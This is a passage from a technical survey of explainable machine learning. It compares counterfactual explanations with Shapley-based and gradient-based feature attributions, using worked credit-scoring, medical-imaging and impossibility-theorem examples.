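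The two-feature model is a hard case for that hypothesis. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues computed frequencies of 0.975 for x1 and 0.967 for x2 with DiCE, and 1.0 and 0.975 with the method of Wachter and colleagues. The features look almost equally important, although one has 4.5 times the weight of the other. One likely reason is that the formula counts a change of 0.001 as a full change. A numerical search that starts from random values rarely returns a continuous feature to exactly its original value, even when the feature didn't need to change.

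Frequencies also depend on how the developer generated the counterfactuals. In the table above, one approval gives frequencies of (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1) depending on the distance. DiCE's variety term can also affect frequencies, because it rewards counterfactuals that change different features. Its weight had little effect in practice. When Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues varied it between 0.25 and 1, the resulting scores correlated above 0.96 with each other on every dataset. This shows that the scores are stable when one DiCE setting changes, but not that they track what the model uses.

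### Dividing the change in output

Meulemeester and colleagues call their version of the Shapley division CounterShapley. In the credit-card example, the two changes raise the score from 0.2 to 0.95. Salary accounts for about 0.40 of the rise (53.3%) and age for about 0.35 (46.7%). The calculation needs one model output for every combination of changed features, so two changes take four outputs and ten take 1,024. Sparse counterfactuals keep the computation small because they change few features, whereas ordinary SHAP has to consider every feature of the input and compare the input with many background examples.

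They also offer a faster method, which makes the most helpful remaining change at each step and credits it with the rise in score it produces. This matches the Shapley division for a linear model, but for other models the credit depends on the order of the changes. In a second loan example, changing the applicant's sex comes first because it raises the score most on its own. Changing the state from New York to California then produces a larger rise, but only because the sex has already changed. The Shapley division averages the credit over all possible orders.

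A single counterfactual is one of many possible comparisons. Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, use a whole set of counterfactuals as the background data for SHAP, and call the result Counterfactual SHAP, or CF-SHAP. The only change to the formula is that v(S) becomes an average over the set:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\, c^{(j)}_{\text{rest}}\bigr)$$

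Because Shapley values are linear in v, a feature's CF-SHAP score is simply the average of its contributions over the individual counterfactuals.

They replace the usual background so that the comparison suits the person. An applicant with new accounts and no mortgage learns little from a comparison with average customers, many of whom own homes and have held accounts for years. Restricting the background to accepted customers doesn't solve this, because they may still be very different from the applicant. Similar customers whom the model accepted make a more useful comparison.

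Contributions leave out the direction of change. Take again the model that approves applicants only if a single feature lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Applicants at 0.35 and 0.65 can have identical contributions, but one has to raise the feature and the other has to lower it. Albini, Long and colleagues therefore add a trend for each feature:

$$\tau_i = \operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} c^{(j)}_i - x_i\Bigr)$$

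The trend for a feature is +1 if its average value in the counterfactuals is higher than in the original input, and −1 if it is lower. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in this average. For example, an approved applicant at 0.5 has counterfactuals just below 0.4 and just above 0.6. These average to 0.5, so the trend is 0 even though this feature alone determines the decision.

"Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations" tested whether CF-SHAP helps people reverse a decision by simulating users who change only the highest-scoring features, in the indicated direction, until the decision flips. It measured the size of the change as the total number of percentiles by which the features moved. The test covered up to 4,000 unfavourable decisions from each of three datasets, on home-equity credit, peer-to-peer loans and wine quality. The counterfactuals were the 100 nearest training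 examples that received the other decision.

On all three datasets, CF-SHAP led to the smaller change more often than SHAP did with any of three standard backgrounds. But some of this advantage may come from better directions rather than better scores. CF-SHAP chose the direction in which to change each feature separately for each individual, while the other methods used one direction per feature for everyone, based on the feature's correlation with the outcome in the training data.

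### When counting and dividing agree

Change frequencies and Shapley contributions are the same under one condition. In *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023) start from three differences between SHAP and counterfactuals. SHAP works with the output score, while a counterfactual only has to change the decision. SHAP's scores add up to a fixed total, unlike change frequencies. SHAP can also grade the features within a single counterfactual, whereas a change count only separates changed features from unchanged ones.

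They remove the difference in what the scores explain by computing CF-SHAP on the decision F, coded as 0 or 1. The resulting scores add up to 1. To give the frequencies the same total, they divide each counted change by the number of features that changed in that counterfactual, n_j:

$$\hat\Psi_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\mathbb{1}\bigl[c^{(j)}_i \neq x_i\bigr]}{n_j}$$

The difference in grading remains, as they show with a logical rule:

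$$F = x_1 \text{ and } \bigl(x_2 \text{ or } (x_3 \text{ and } x_4)\bigr)$$

In one example, features 1 to 5 are all 0 in a rejected input and all 1 in its counterfactual. Normalised frequency gives each feature a score of 1/5. The Shapley scores for features 1 to 5 are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 0, respectively.

The Shapley scores come from switching the features one at a time, in every possible order, and counting how often each switch flips the decision. Switching x5 never does, because the rule doesn't use it, so only the 24 orders of the other four features matter. Switching x1 flips the decision in 14 of them, x2 in 6, and x3 and x4 in 2 each. Switching x3 flips it only when x1 and x4 have already switched and x2 has not.

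These scores match the roles of the changes. Changing x1 back to 0 makes the application fail again, so that change is necessary. Any one of x2, x3 and x4 can be changed back alone without affecting the decision, but changing x2 back together with x3 or x4 makes the application fail. The change in x5 is irrelevant. Counting can't reveal any of this, because it doesn't involve running the model on the intermediate inputs.

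Albini, Sharma and colleagues call a counterfactual maximally sparse if restoring one or more of its changed features to their original values always undoes the new decision. They prove that if every counterfactual in a set is maximally sparse, the normalised frequency with which each feature changes equals its Shapley score for the decision.

To prove this, we switch the changed features to their new values one at a time. Every change is necessary, so the decision flips only at the last switch. If n features changed, each comes last in 1/n of the orders, so its Shapley score is 1/n. Its normalised frequency is also 1/n, by definition. Unchanged features get zero under both. Since the two scores agree for every counterfactual, their averages over the set agree too.

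There are two ways to prune the example, and they produce different scores.

| Counterfactual | Score | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five changes | Normalised frequency | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| All five changes | Shapley, on the decision | 7/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Only x1 and x2 | Both | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only x1, x3 and x4 | Both | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

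Pruning replaces the original counterfactual, so the frequencies and Shapley scores computed afterward both describe the pruned version. The frequencies therefore still don't give the original's Shapley scores. Even averaging over the two pruned versions gives x1 only 5/12, while its Shapley score in the original is 7/12.

The theorem also applies only to the decision. In the two-feature model, the closest counterfactual by straight-line distance is maximally sparse, since restoring either feature brings the score back above 0.5. Both features therefore get 1/2 for the decision, the same as their normalised frequencies, but their contributions to the output score are still 20 to 1. Both results are correct, because neither change flips the decision alone and one of them accounts for about 95% of the lost score.

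The two scores agree whenever the counterfactual is maximally sparse, but they can also agree when it isn't. For example, if a model approves whenever at least two of three features are 1, and all three change from 0 to 1, each feature gets 1/3 under both scores, although any one of the changes could be left out. Albini, Sharma and colleagues give an exact condition that covers such cases, but concede that in practice it amounts to requiring equal Shapley scores.

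They extend the theorem to other methods that divide credit equally among features when all of them are necessary, including the Banzhaf value, which weights every combination of features equally instead of every order. The theorem holds for the Banzhaf value only if its scores are rescaled to add up to 1, since it gives three necessary features 1/4 each.

They explained 1,000 predictions on each of three datasets: home-equity credit, peer-to-peer loans from Lending Club, and census income. The counterfactuals were again the 100 nearest examples with the other decision. They changed one element of the explanation at a time and compared the feature rankings before and after using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

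| What they changed | Rank correlation across the three datasets |
|---|---|
| Normalising the frequencies | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Making counterfactuals maximally sparse, frequency scores | 0.03 to 0.77 |
| Making counterfactuals maximally sparse, Shapley scores | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Explaining the decision instead of the score, original counterfactuals | 0.89 |
| Explaining the decision instead of the score, maximally sparse counterfactuals | 0.94 to 0.97 |

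At the low end, the frequency rankings before and after removing unnecessary changes were almost unrelated. This is a serious problem for counting changes in real examples. Two people nearly always differ in a continuous feature such as income and often agree on a yes-or-no feature, so the count partly reflects how many values a feature can take. The Shapley rankings changed less because irrelevant features already scored zero.

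The choice between score and decision had little effect on the rankings. But a rank correlation depends only on the order of the feature scores, so it would be the same whether the ratio between two scores was 20 to 1 or 2 to 1.

### Dividing an interaction along the path

The Shapley division uses only inputs in which each feature has either its old value or its new one. Belahcen and Mussard argue that this restriction loses information about interactions, the parts of a change in output that occur only when several features change together.

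Their example is the function

$$g = x_1 x_2^2 + x_3,$$

with all three features going from 0 to 1. Changing x1 or x2 alone has no effect, and changing both adds 1 to the output. Shapley values split that 1 equally, just as they would if the term were x1 times x2 without the square.

Aumann-SHAP divides each feature's change into m small steps, treats every step as a separate player in the game, and adds up the credit for each feature's steps. With m = 1 it is the ordinary Shapley division. As m grows, and if the function is smooth, the shares of the interaction approach those from integrating the gradient along the straight line between the two inputs:

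$$\int_0^1 t^2\,dt = \tfrac{1}{3} \;\text{ for } x_1, \qquad \int_0^1 2t^2\,dt = \tfrac{2}{3} \;\text{ for } x_2.$$

This is the calculation that Integrated Gradients performs. At m = 50 the scores are already 0.333 and 0.667.

These shares depend on the path, so Belahcen and Mussard claim too much when they treat them as the truth and the equal split as biased. If x1 changes completely before x2 starts to change, x2 gets all the credit, and if x2 changes first, x1 does. A counterfactual gives only the two endpoints, not the path between them. A straight line is a reasonable convention for quantities that can change together gradually, such as income and savings. It is harder to justify for a feature like having a bank account, which has no halfway value. For such features, the method mixes the model's outputs at the two endpoints.

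How much this matters depends on the size of the interactions. On German Credit, Aumann-SHAP ranked the features differently from the equal split for 17 of 138 applicants (12.3%). For one applicant, the score rose by 0.66, and both methods gave the most credit to the checking account. The equal split put credit history (0.18) second, ahead of loans held elsewhere (0.13), while Aumann-SHAP put loans held elsewhere (0.11) ahead of credit history (0.09).

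Belahcen and Mussard compare a patient whom the model should classify as healthy with one who had heart disease. The second patient had higher cholesterol, a lower maximum heart rate and a larger exercise-related change in the electrocardiogram. For the interaction among these three features, the equal split gives cholesterol +0.0034, and Aumann-SHAP gives it −0.0044. Belahcen and Mussard call the positive score a sign error that could misdirect treatment. But neither score is evidence about what cholesterol does in the patient. The whole interaction also accounts for only 0.0103 of the model's output, and cholesterol's total score includes a separate part for its effect on its own.

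### Difference maps in medical images

In image analysis, people often subtract a counterfactual image from the original and use the resulting difference map as the explanation. For a scan that shows disease, the counterfactual is a generated healthy version of the same scan, and the bright areas of the map are supposed to show the disease.

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, compared maps of the change between an input and its counterfactual with Integrated Gradients, using the same counterfactual as the baseline. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's change by the average gradient along the path, so a pixel that changed a lot gets a low score if the classifier barely responds to it. In a linear model, that gradient is the feature's weight, which accounts for the difference between 20 to 1 and 4.5 to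 1.

The experiments used pressure recordings of the oesophagus, chest X-rays and brain scans. One set of counterfactuals came from a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image and rebuilds it, and another from a diffusion model, which adds noise to an image and then removes it. The table shows the share of each map's total score that fell outside the region annotated as diseased, so lower is better.

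| Images | Autoencoder: difference map | Autoencoder: Integrated Gradients | Diffusion: difference map | Diffusion: Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oesophageal pressure | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Brain scan | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Integrated Gradients did better in every pair. It also did better on two other measures of overlap, except for a near tie on the pressure recordings, where the autoencoder's difference map scored 0.33 for ranking diseased pixels above healthy ones and Integrated Gradients scored 0.32. Geiger and colleagues attribute the general gap to imperfect counterfactuals. A generator changes healthy tissue slightly across the whole image, and a difference map shows all of those changes.

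Most of the score fell outside the annotated region, even with Integrated Gradients. The maps may still be accurate, because the annotations mark where the disease is, and the classifier may rely on something else. Geiger and colleagues tested this by removing a map's scores outside the annotated region, then replacing the pixels with the highest remaining scores. If the classifier relied on those pixels, its confidence should have dropped quickly, but it didn't on any of the datasets. They couldn't tell whether the classifier was using other parts of the image or reacting to the unnatural replacements. If it was using other parts, a map that showed them accurately would have scored worse against the annotations.

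## Whether a counterfactual counts as an attribution

The difference maps that Geiger and colleagues tested have one number for every pixel, like any other heat map. Whether they count as attributions depends on the definition. Some researchers use the word for anything that gives each feature a number, and others only for scores that divide up the model's output among the features. Subtracting the original input from a counterfactual gives an attribution in the first sense but not the second. The choice of definition matters most for two impossibility theorems about attributions, because only one of them holds for counterfactuals.

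### The argument for inclusion

Fokkema and colleagues define an attribution method for a model as any function that turns an input into a vector with one entry per feature, and they treat the displacement as such a vector. Step by step, the argument is:

1. An attribution method is any rule that takes an input and returns one number for each feature.
2. A counterfactual method takes an input x and returns another input c with the same features.
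3. Subtracting x from c gives the displacement, which has one number for each feature.
4. Adding the displacement to x gives c again, so the subtraction loses nothing.
5. A counterfactual method is therefore an attribution method in a different notation.

In the two-feature model, the approved input (1, 1) has the counterfactual (0.88, 1), so the displacement is (−0.12, 0). Adding the displacement to the input recovers the counterfactual. Change frequencies don't allow this because they omit how far each feature moved and in which direction.

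The argument depends mostly on step 1. Taken literally, that step allows a rule that gives every feature the number 7 whatever the model does. Fokkema and colleagues describe attributions informally as weights that indicate importance, but their formal definition doesn't require this. They had good reason to leave it out, because they wanted to prove that no attribution method can do a certain thing, and a looser definition makes such a proof cover more methods. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* starts from an equally loose definition, any function from a model, a baseline and an input to a set of numbers, and adds conditions later. A definition chosen to make a negative result general is a poor guide to what kind of explanation something is.

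Form alone can't settle the question, because the same argument in reverse would make an attribution a counterfactual. The attribution scores for (1, 1) were 0.45 and 0.10. Adding them to the input gives (1.45, 1.10), which has the form of a counterfactual. But this point lies outside the range of both features, and the model's formula gives it a score of 0.76, which is farther from a refusal than the score for (1, 1).

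Liu and colleagues count counterfactual explanations as feature attribution for a different reason. They take feature attribution to measure how relevant features are to the output, and one way to measure this is to make small, controlled changes to the input, as a counterfactual explanation does. They study models that predict events such as earthquakes from a history of earlier events, and they explain a prediction by selecting some of those earlier events. If the only possible change is to remove an event, a counterfactual is a list of events to remove, which is easily read as scoring those events 1 and the rest 0. The classification is less natural for a feature like income, where the applicant mainly wants to know the new value.

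### Whether the scores have to divide the output

Sarpong and Commey define attribution narrowly, as decomposing one prediction into a contribution from each feature. They put counterfactuals under the broader heading of explanation, along with explanations based on examples, concepts and rules, and exclude them from their survey.

Albini, Sharma and colleagues apply a similar standard when they say that change frequencies are not feature attributions because they don't distribute the model's output. In the two-feature model, DiCE's frequencies of 0.975 and 0.967 add up to 1.94, although the decision changed by only 1. Displacements don't distribute the output either, since moving from (1, 1) to (0.889, 1) gives a total displacement of −0.111 but lowers the score by 0.05.

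However, completeness doesn't show that scores are informative, because it is too easy to satisfy. Normalised change frequencies are complete, but in the example of Albini, Sharma and colleagues, they gave each of the five changed features a fifth of the credit, including one that the model never uses.

Requiring completeness would also exclude methods that almost everyone calls attributions. LIME doesn't guarantee it, and a plain gradient has it only in special cases. Sarpong and Commey cover both in their survey and describe completeness as a property that an attribution method may or may not have. If LIME can be an attribution without completeness, lacking it isn't a good reason to exclude displacements.

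A better objection is that a displacement doesn't measure anything about the output. A gradient gives the change in output per unit of a feature, a LIME coefficient estimates the effect of including a feature, and a Shapley value is an amount of output. Each entry in a displacement is a change in a feature, in units such as pounds or years. The changes flip the decision together, and no single entry shows how much its feature contributed. This objection distinguishes displacements from all three of the usual methods, while completeness does not.

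Those who count counterfactuals as attributions can reply that some displacements carry information about the output. If the counterfactual is maximally sparse, every nonzero entry belongs to a feature whose change was necessary, which is why normalised frequencies and Shapley scores for the decision agree in that case. But each entry shows only whether the feature's change was necessary, and the size of the entry adds nothing to this. If the counterfactual is taken from a real person's record, a nonzero entry doesn't reliably show even that, because two people can differ in features that the model ignores.

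### One input, many explanations

*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), which classes counterfactuals as example-based explanations, notes that one input usually has several counterfactuals, each with a different "story" of how the outcome came about. This is another difficulty for counting a counterfactual as an attribution, because an attribution method, as step 1 defines it, returns a single vector.

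But attributions have a similar problem. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) compared four Shapley-value methods using two toy models that recommend whether a moving company should hire an applicant. One model recommends every man, and the other recommends only men who lift well. In the data, 10% of applicants are women who don't lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 50% are men who do. The table shows the exact scores for a man who lifts well, whom both models recommend.

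| Model and feature | IME | QII | KernelSHAP | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends every man: score for being male | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Recommends every man: score for lifting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Recommends men who lift well: score for being male | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.028 |
| Recommends men who lift well: score for lifting | 0.375 | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.472 |

The methods differ only in how they fill in absent features. SHAP, in its original definition, draws their values from people who share the features that are present. It therefore gives lifting half the credit in a model that ignores lifting, because lifting is correlated with the feature the model uses. KernelSHAP draws the values from the whole dataset, QII draws each feature separately, and IME treats every possible value as equally likely.

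So a prediction has one attribution only after someone has chosen a method and a baseline, just as it has one counterfactual only after someone has chosen a distance, a search method and a rule for breaking ties. The objection does hold against methods such as DiCE, which return a set of counterfactuals on purpose, because a set of vectors doesn't satisfy step 1, however wide the definition.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, list desirable properties specific to counterfactuals and derive five types of counterfactual explanation from them. Some types explain one decision, while others describe how the system decides in general. The argument from displacement doesn't apply to the general types, because they have no original input to subtract.

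### Attributions as answers to "what if" questions

Attributions can also be counted as counterfactuals, because many attribution methods change the input and run the model again. Occlusion, an early method for images, covers part of a picture with a grey square and records how much the prediction changes. Merrick and Taly describe Shapley methods in terms of composite inputs, which take some features from the actual input and the rest from a reference input. In the two-feature model with (0, 0) as the reference, the composite inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their scores are 0, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.55, and the Shapley values depend only on these scores.

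*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) describes 26 existing methods this way. A longer paper on the same framework, *Explaining by Removing* (2020), compares them to what psychologists call a subtractive counterfactual, in which a person imagines that an event hadn't happened and considers what would have followed. On this view, an attribution summarizes the answers to many counterfactual questions.

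That is right if "counterfactual" means any question about a changed input, but counterfactual explanations answer a more specific question. Liu and colleagues classify them as attributions, yet distinguish them from counterfactual prediction, which estimates the output for a given alternative input. A counterfactual explanation instead searches for an alternative input that produces a different output. Attribution methods make counterfactual predictions, and their changed inputs don't have to flip the decision.

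For example, if the reference for the approved input (1, 1) is (0.95, 0.95), the four composite inputs score 0.5225, 0.5275, 0.545 and 0.55, and the model approves all of them. The Shapley values, 0.0225 and 0.005, are good attributions, but they don't summarise any counterfactuals in the sense of inputs that get a different decision. *Explaining by Removing* likewise describes counterfactual explanations as a different form of counterfactual reasoning from its own.

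The two kinds of explanation are most alike when both answer the same contrastive question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets Shapley values as explaining why the model gave this output rather than its average output. The model may not give the average output for any input. In the two-feature model, for example, every decision is 0 or 1, but the average is about 0.028 if all inputs are equally likely. Merrick and Taly instead compare the input with particular reference inputs, so the question becomes why the model gave this output rather than its output for a given reference.

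If a feature attribution uses a counterfactual as its reference input, both explanations compare the same two inputs. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) generate a counterfactual image, then use a separate dataset of image descriptions to compute attribution scores for what changed. They call this a unification, but the scores accompany the counterfactual and don't replace it.

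### How surveys classify counterfactuals

Most surveys treat counterfactuals and attributions separately, even when their definitions would allow them to combine the two. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) want a common framework for methods that trace a model's output to its input features, training data or internal components. They define attribution as a function that assigns scores to any of these, which is broad enough to include the displacement between an input and its counterfactual. Yet their table of representative methods lists none that generate counterfactual explanations. They do describe testing attributions by checking whether the scores help someone find changes that flip the output.

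Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, divide explanations into feature attributions and contrastive explanations, and class counterfactuals as contrastive. They list unifying the two classes as an open problem, partly because they think the two can complement each other, and mention the displacement argument in that discussion. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, treats attribution, concepts, visual counterfactuals and explanations in ordinary language as separate families. *DocVCE* (2025), which generates counterfactual images of documents, divides explanations into three types and also separates counterfactuals from attributions.

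Liu and colleagues are the exception. Fokkema and colleagues are more cautious than the five steps suggest. They call counterfactual explanations "closely related to attributions" and say one can regard the displacement as an attribution.

These classifications are weak evidence about what a counterfactual is, because authors often choose categories to organise a literature review and rarely argue for them. They are better evidence of how people use the terms, so a reader who meets "feature attribution" without a definition should assume that it leaves counterfactuals out.

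### Recourse without sudden jumps

The best case for counting counterfactuals as attributions is the theorem of Fokkema and colleagues, which uses the wide definition of attribution and so applies to counterfactuals. The theorem concerns two properties that an explanation given to an affected person should have.

One is that the explanation should point towards recourse. Suppose a person can change their input by at most some distance, their reach. An attribution method φ is recourse sensitive if, whenever at least one input within reach gives the person what they want, the scores point towards such an input:

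$$\varphi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some satisfactory } y \text{ within reach of } x.$$

This requirement is lenient. Only the direction of the scores matters, so they can have any scale. If several inputs are satisfactory, the scores may point towards any of them, and if none are, the scores can be anything.

The other property is robustness, which here means that the scores change continuously with the input. People who are almost identical should get almost identical explanations.

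By the theorem, for any positive reach, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties. This holds for almost any goal that depends only on the model's output before and after the change, such as getting approved or raising a credit score by 50 points.

A model with one feature shows why. Let f(x) = x², and let the model approve when f(x) is at least 1, so it refuses anyone whose x is strictly between −1 and 1. Let the reach be 1.

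1. An applicant at 0.1 is 0.9 away from approval at 1 and 1.1 away from approval at −1. Only the first is within reach, so the score has to be positive. The same is true for every applicant between 0 and 1.
2. For an applicant at −0.1 the distances are reversed, so the score has to be negative, and the same is true for every applicant between −1 and 0.
3. A continuous score that is negative just to the left of 0 and positive just to the right must equal 0 at 0.
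4. But an applicant at 0 can reach both 1 and −1, each exactly 1 away. Recourse exists, so the score has to point one way or the other and can't be 0.

For this model and goal, the conflict occurs only when the reach is at least 1 and less than 2. If the reach is less than 1, applicants near 0 have no recourse, so the score can pass through zero there without misleading anyone. If it is 2 or more, every refused applicant can get to 1, so a constant score of +1 has both properties. For these other values, the general proof uses a different function, with a flat region in the middle and recourse in either direction.

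No attribution method can have all of the properties on such models. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over randomly altered copies of the input, fails to provide recourse. For f(x) = x², its score is 2x, which is continuous but equals 0 at x = 0, where the applicant could increase f by moving in either direction.

The closest counterfactual is always recourse sensitive, because if the closest satisfactory input is out of reach, so are all the others. But it is not continuous. Its displacement is 1 − x for applicants to the right of 0 and −1 − x for those to the left, so it jumps from about −1 to about +1 as x passes 0. A similar jump occurs in two dimensions if a model refuses every input inside a circle. The nearest way out is straight away from the centre, so an applicant at the centre has equally near exits in every direction. Whichever exit the method picks for that applicant,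 some applicants very close by get a very different explanation.

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the problem for images with a website that checks profile pictures. It accepts a picture if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and of the background is large enough. For one rejected picture, gradient methods gave every pixel a score of 0. SHAP gave every pixel the same tiny negative score, and LIME, with the person and the background as its two regions, gave every pixel the same large positive score. None of these scores helps the user, because brightening or darkening the whole picture equally leaves the contrast unchanged, while darkening only the background would have got the picture accepted.

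When the purpose is recourse, Fokkema and colleagues recommend prioritising recourse over robustness, which favours counterfactuals. For some models, the same explanation method can achieve both. If the inputs that get the wanted decision form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set, every input has exactly one closest counterfactual by Euclidean distance, and that counterfactual moves continuously with the input. Linear models satisfy this condition, but adding a squared feature can break it.

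The theorem therefore gives developers a reason to consider displacements and attribution scores together. But its proof uses only the fact that the method gives each person a single direction, not the idea that the numbers measure importance, so the same proof would work for a theorem about recommendations. The theorem doesn't show that counterfactuals and attributions are the same kind of explanation for other purposes.

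### Giving more than one answer

Fokkema and colleagues suggest that a method could avoid the conflict by returning a set of directions. They say only that this makes robustness easier to satisfy, and the example with x² shows that whether this works depends on which directions the set includes.

Suppose the set contains only changes within a reach of 1. An applicant just to the right of 0 sees ways to move right, one just to the left sees ways to move left, and only an applicant at exactly 0 sees both, so options still appear and disappear suddenly. Suppose instead that the set always contains the nearest approval on each side, even if it is out of reach. An applicant at 0.1 then sees +0.9 and −1.1, and an applicant at −0.1 sees +1.1 and −0.9. Both options change smoothly with the applicant's value, but some people are shown an option they can't use.

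A set of counterfactuals avoids this problem because the explanation is no longer one number per feature. If a developer reduces the set to a single vector, the problem returns. The average of the two displacements is −x, which is 0 for the applicant at 0. For the applicant at 0.1 it is −0.1, which points away from the only approval within reach. A developer who offers several counterfactuals should therefore show them separately.

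### A theorem that counterfactuals escape

The main result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* assumes that the scores are complete and linear, so it doesn't apply to displacements. The paper treats the user of an attribution as choosing between two hypotheses about the model. For instance, the user sees the score for income and has to decide whether a small raise would increase or decrease the model's output.

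Let p₀ be the user's chance of answering correctly when the output increases, and p₁ the chance when it decreases, each for the least favourable model of its type. For any way of drawing a conclusion from complete and linear scores, the theorem states that

$$p_0 + p_1 \le 1.$$

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin already gets 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough, as it usually is for neural networks, and that the baseline isn't confined to the immediate neighbourhood of the input.

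With one feature, completeness requires the score to equal f(x) − f(x′), and those two outputs don't determine whether f is rising or falling at x. The table compares two models for an applicant at x = 2, with a baseline of 0 and approval at an output of 1.2.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | x/2 | x up to 1.5, then 3 − x |
| Output at the baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Output at x = 2 | 1 | 1 |
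| Complete attribution score | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of raising x slightly | output rises | output falls |
| Closest approved input | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Displacement | +0.4 | −0.2 |

The attribution scores are identical, although one applicant should raise x and the other should lower it. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features. If a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, linearity requires each feature's score to equal the score its function would get alone. One can then change how the model behaves near the input without changing the score.

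The displacements in the last row distinguish the two models. They aren't tied to the difference between two outputs, so the proof doesn't apply to them. It also doesn't apply to plain gradients, which are 0.5 for Model A and −1 for Model B. The paper proves that, for a small enough change, gradients always give the right answer to a closely related question, whether the output responds to a feature at all. A gradient is an attribution in the wide sense but generally not in the narrow one, so whether the theorem applies depends on completeness and linearity, not on whether people call the method an attribution.

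Shapley contributions with a counterfactual as the baseline are an intermediate case. They are complete, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover them, because it holds the baseline fixed while the model varies. A counterfactual changes with the model, as it does from 2.4 to 1.8 in the table.

Sarpong and Commey say the result shows that no feature-attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That is broader than what the paper proves. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity, and the theorem shows what users therefore can't learn from them.

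The theorem is about the worst case, but the paper also gives evidence that the problem is common. One result concerns models of the form axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, for a certain range of baselines, any complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope more than a quarter of the time.

The experiments used standard datasets, with ten neural networks trained on each and 20 test inputs per network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data. On images, all of the methods were about as good as guessing, so dropping completeness isn't enough to make an attribution useful for this task.

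The paper recommends asking a precise question and then running the model many times to answer it. A counterfactual search does something similar, since it can run the model on the input it returns. But the answer is certain only for that input. In Model B, lowering x from 2 to 1.8 gets an applicant approved, but lowering it further to 1.1 gives an output of 1.1 and another refusal.

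## Testing whether high-scoring features are necessary or sufficient

An attribution ranks features by importance, and a counterfactual search can test the ranking. If the search finds a different decision by changing only the top-ranked feature, that feature's value was necessary for the original decision. If no combination of changes to the other features alters the decision while the top-ranked feature stays fixed, its value was sufficient.

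In the two-feature model, both features of the approved input (1, 1) are necessary, because the model refuses if x1 alone falls below 0.889 or x2 alone falls below 0.5. Neither is sufficient, because the model can still refuse when one feature is held at 1 and the other falls. Both features get the same results on these tests, although their attribution scores are 0.45 and 0.10.

The two features differ in how often changing them changes the decision. If the changed feature's value is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, changing x1 alone leads to a refusal 89% of the time, and changing x2 alone does so 50% of the time. Holding x1 at 1 while x2 varies therefore keeps the approval 50% of the time, while holding x2 fixed as x1 varies keeps it only 11% of the time.

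### Halpern's definition of a cause

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues base the test on the work of Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who has formally defined what it means for one event to cause another. Their example is a model with three yes-or-no features that approves if

$$0.4\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2 + 0.1\,x_3 \ge 0.5.$$

With all three features at 1, the score is 0.6. Changing x1 to 0 leads to a refusal, so x1 is a but-for cause, meaning that the decision would have been different without its current value. Changing x2 to 0 lowers the score to 0.5, which is still enough for approval. But if x3 were 0, the decision would depend on x2, so x2 also counts as an actual cause.

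A set of features is sufficient if its values guarantee the decision whatever the other features are. No single feature is sufficient here, but x1 and x2 together are. Because few real models have explanations that are fully necessary and sufficient, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues measure both properties by degree. For a feature with actual value a and an original decision y,

$$\alpha_j = \Pr\bigl(\text{changing } x_j \text{ changes } F \,\big|\, x_j = a,\ F = y\bigr), \qquad \beta_j = \Pr\bigl(F = y \,\big|\, x_j \leftarrow a\bigr).$$

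The arrow means setting the feature to a, whatever its value was before. In the two-feature model, the 89% and 50% are the values of α for x1 and x2, and the 50% and 11% are the values of β.

They estimate both with ordinary counterfactual searches, asking for K counterfactuals for each of N inputs:

$$\text{Necessity}_j = \frac{V_{\text{only } j}}{KN}, \qquad \text{Sufficiency}_j = \frac{V_{\text{all}} - V_{\text{all but } j}}{KN}$$

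V is the number of valid, distinct counterfactuals the search finds, and its subscript gives the features the search is allowed to change. The subtraction accounts for searches that fail even when every feature is allowed to change.

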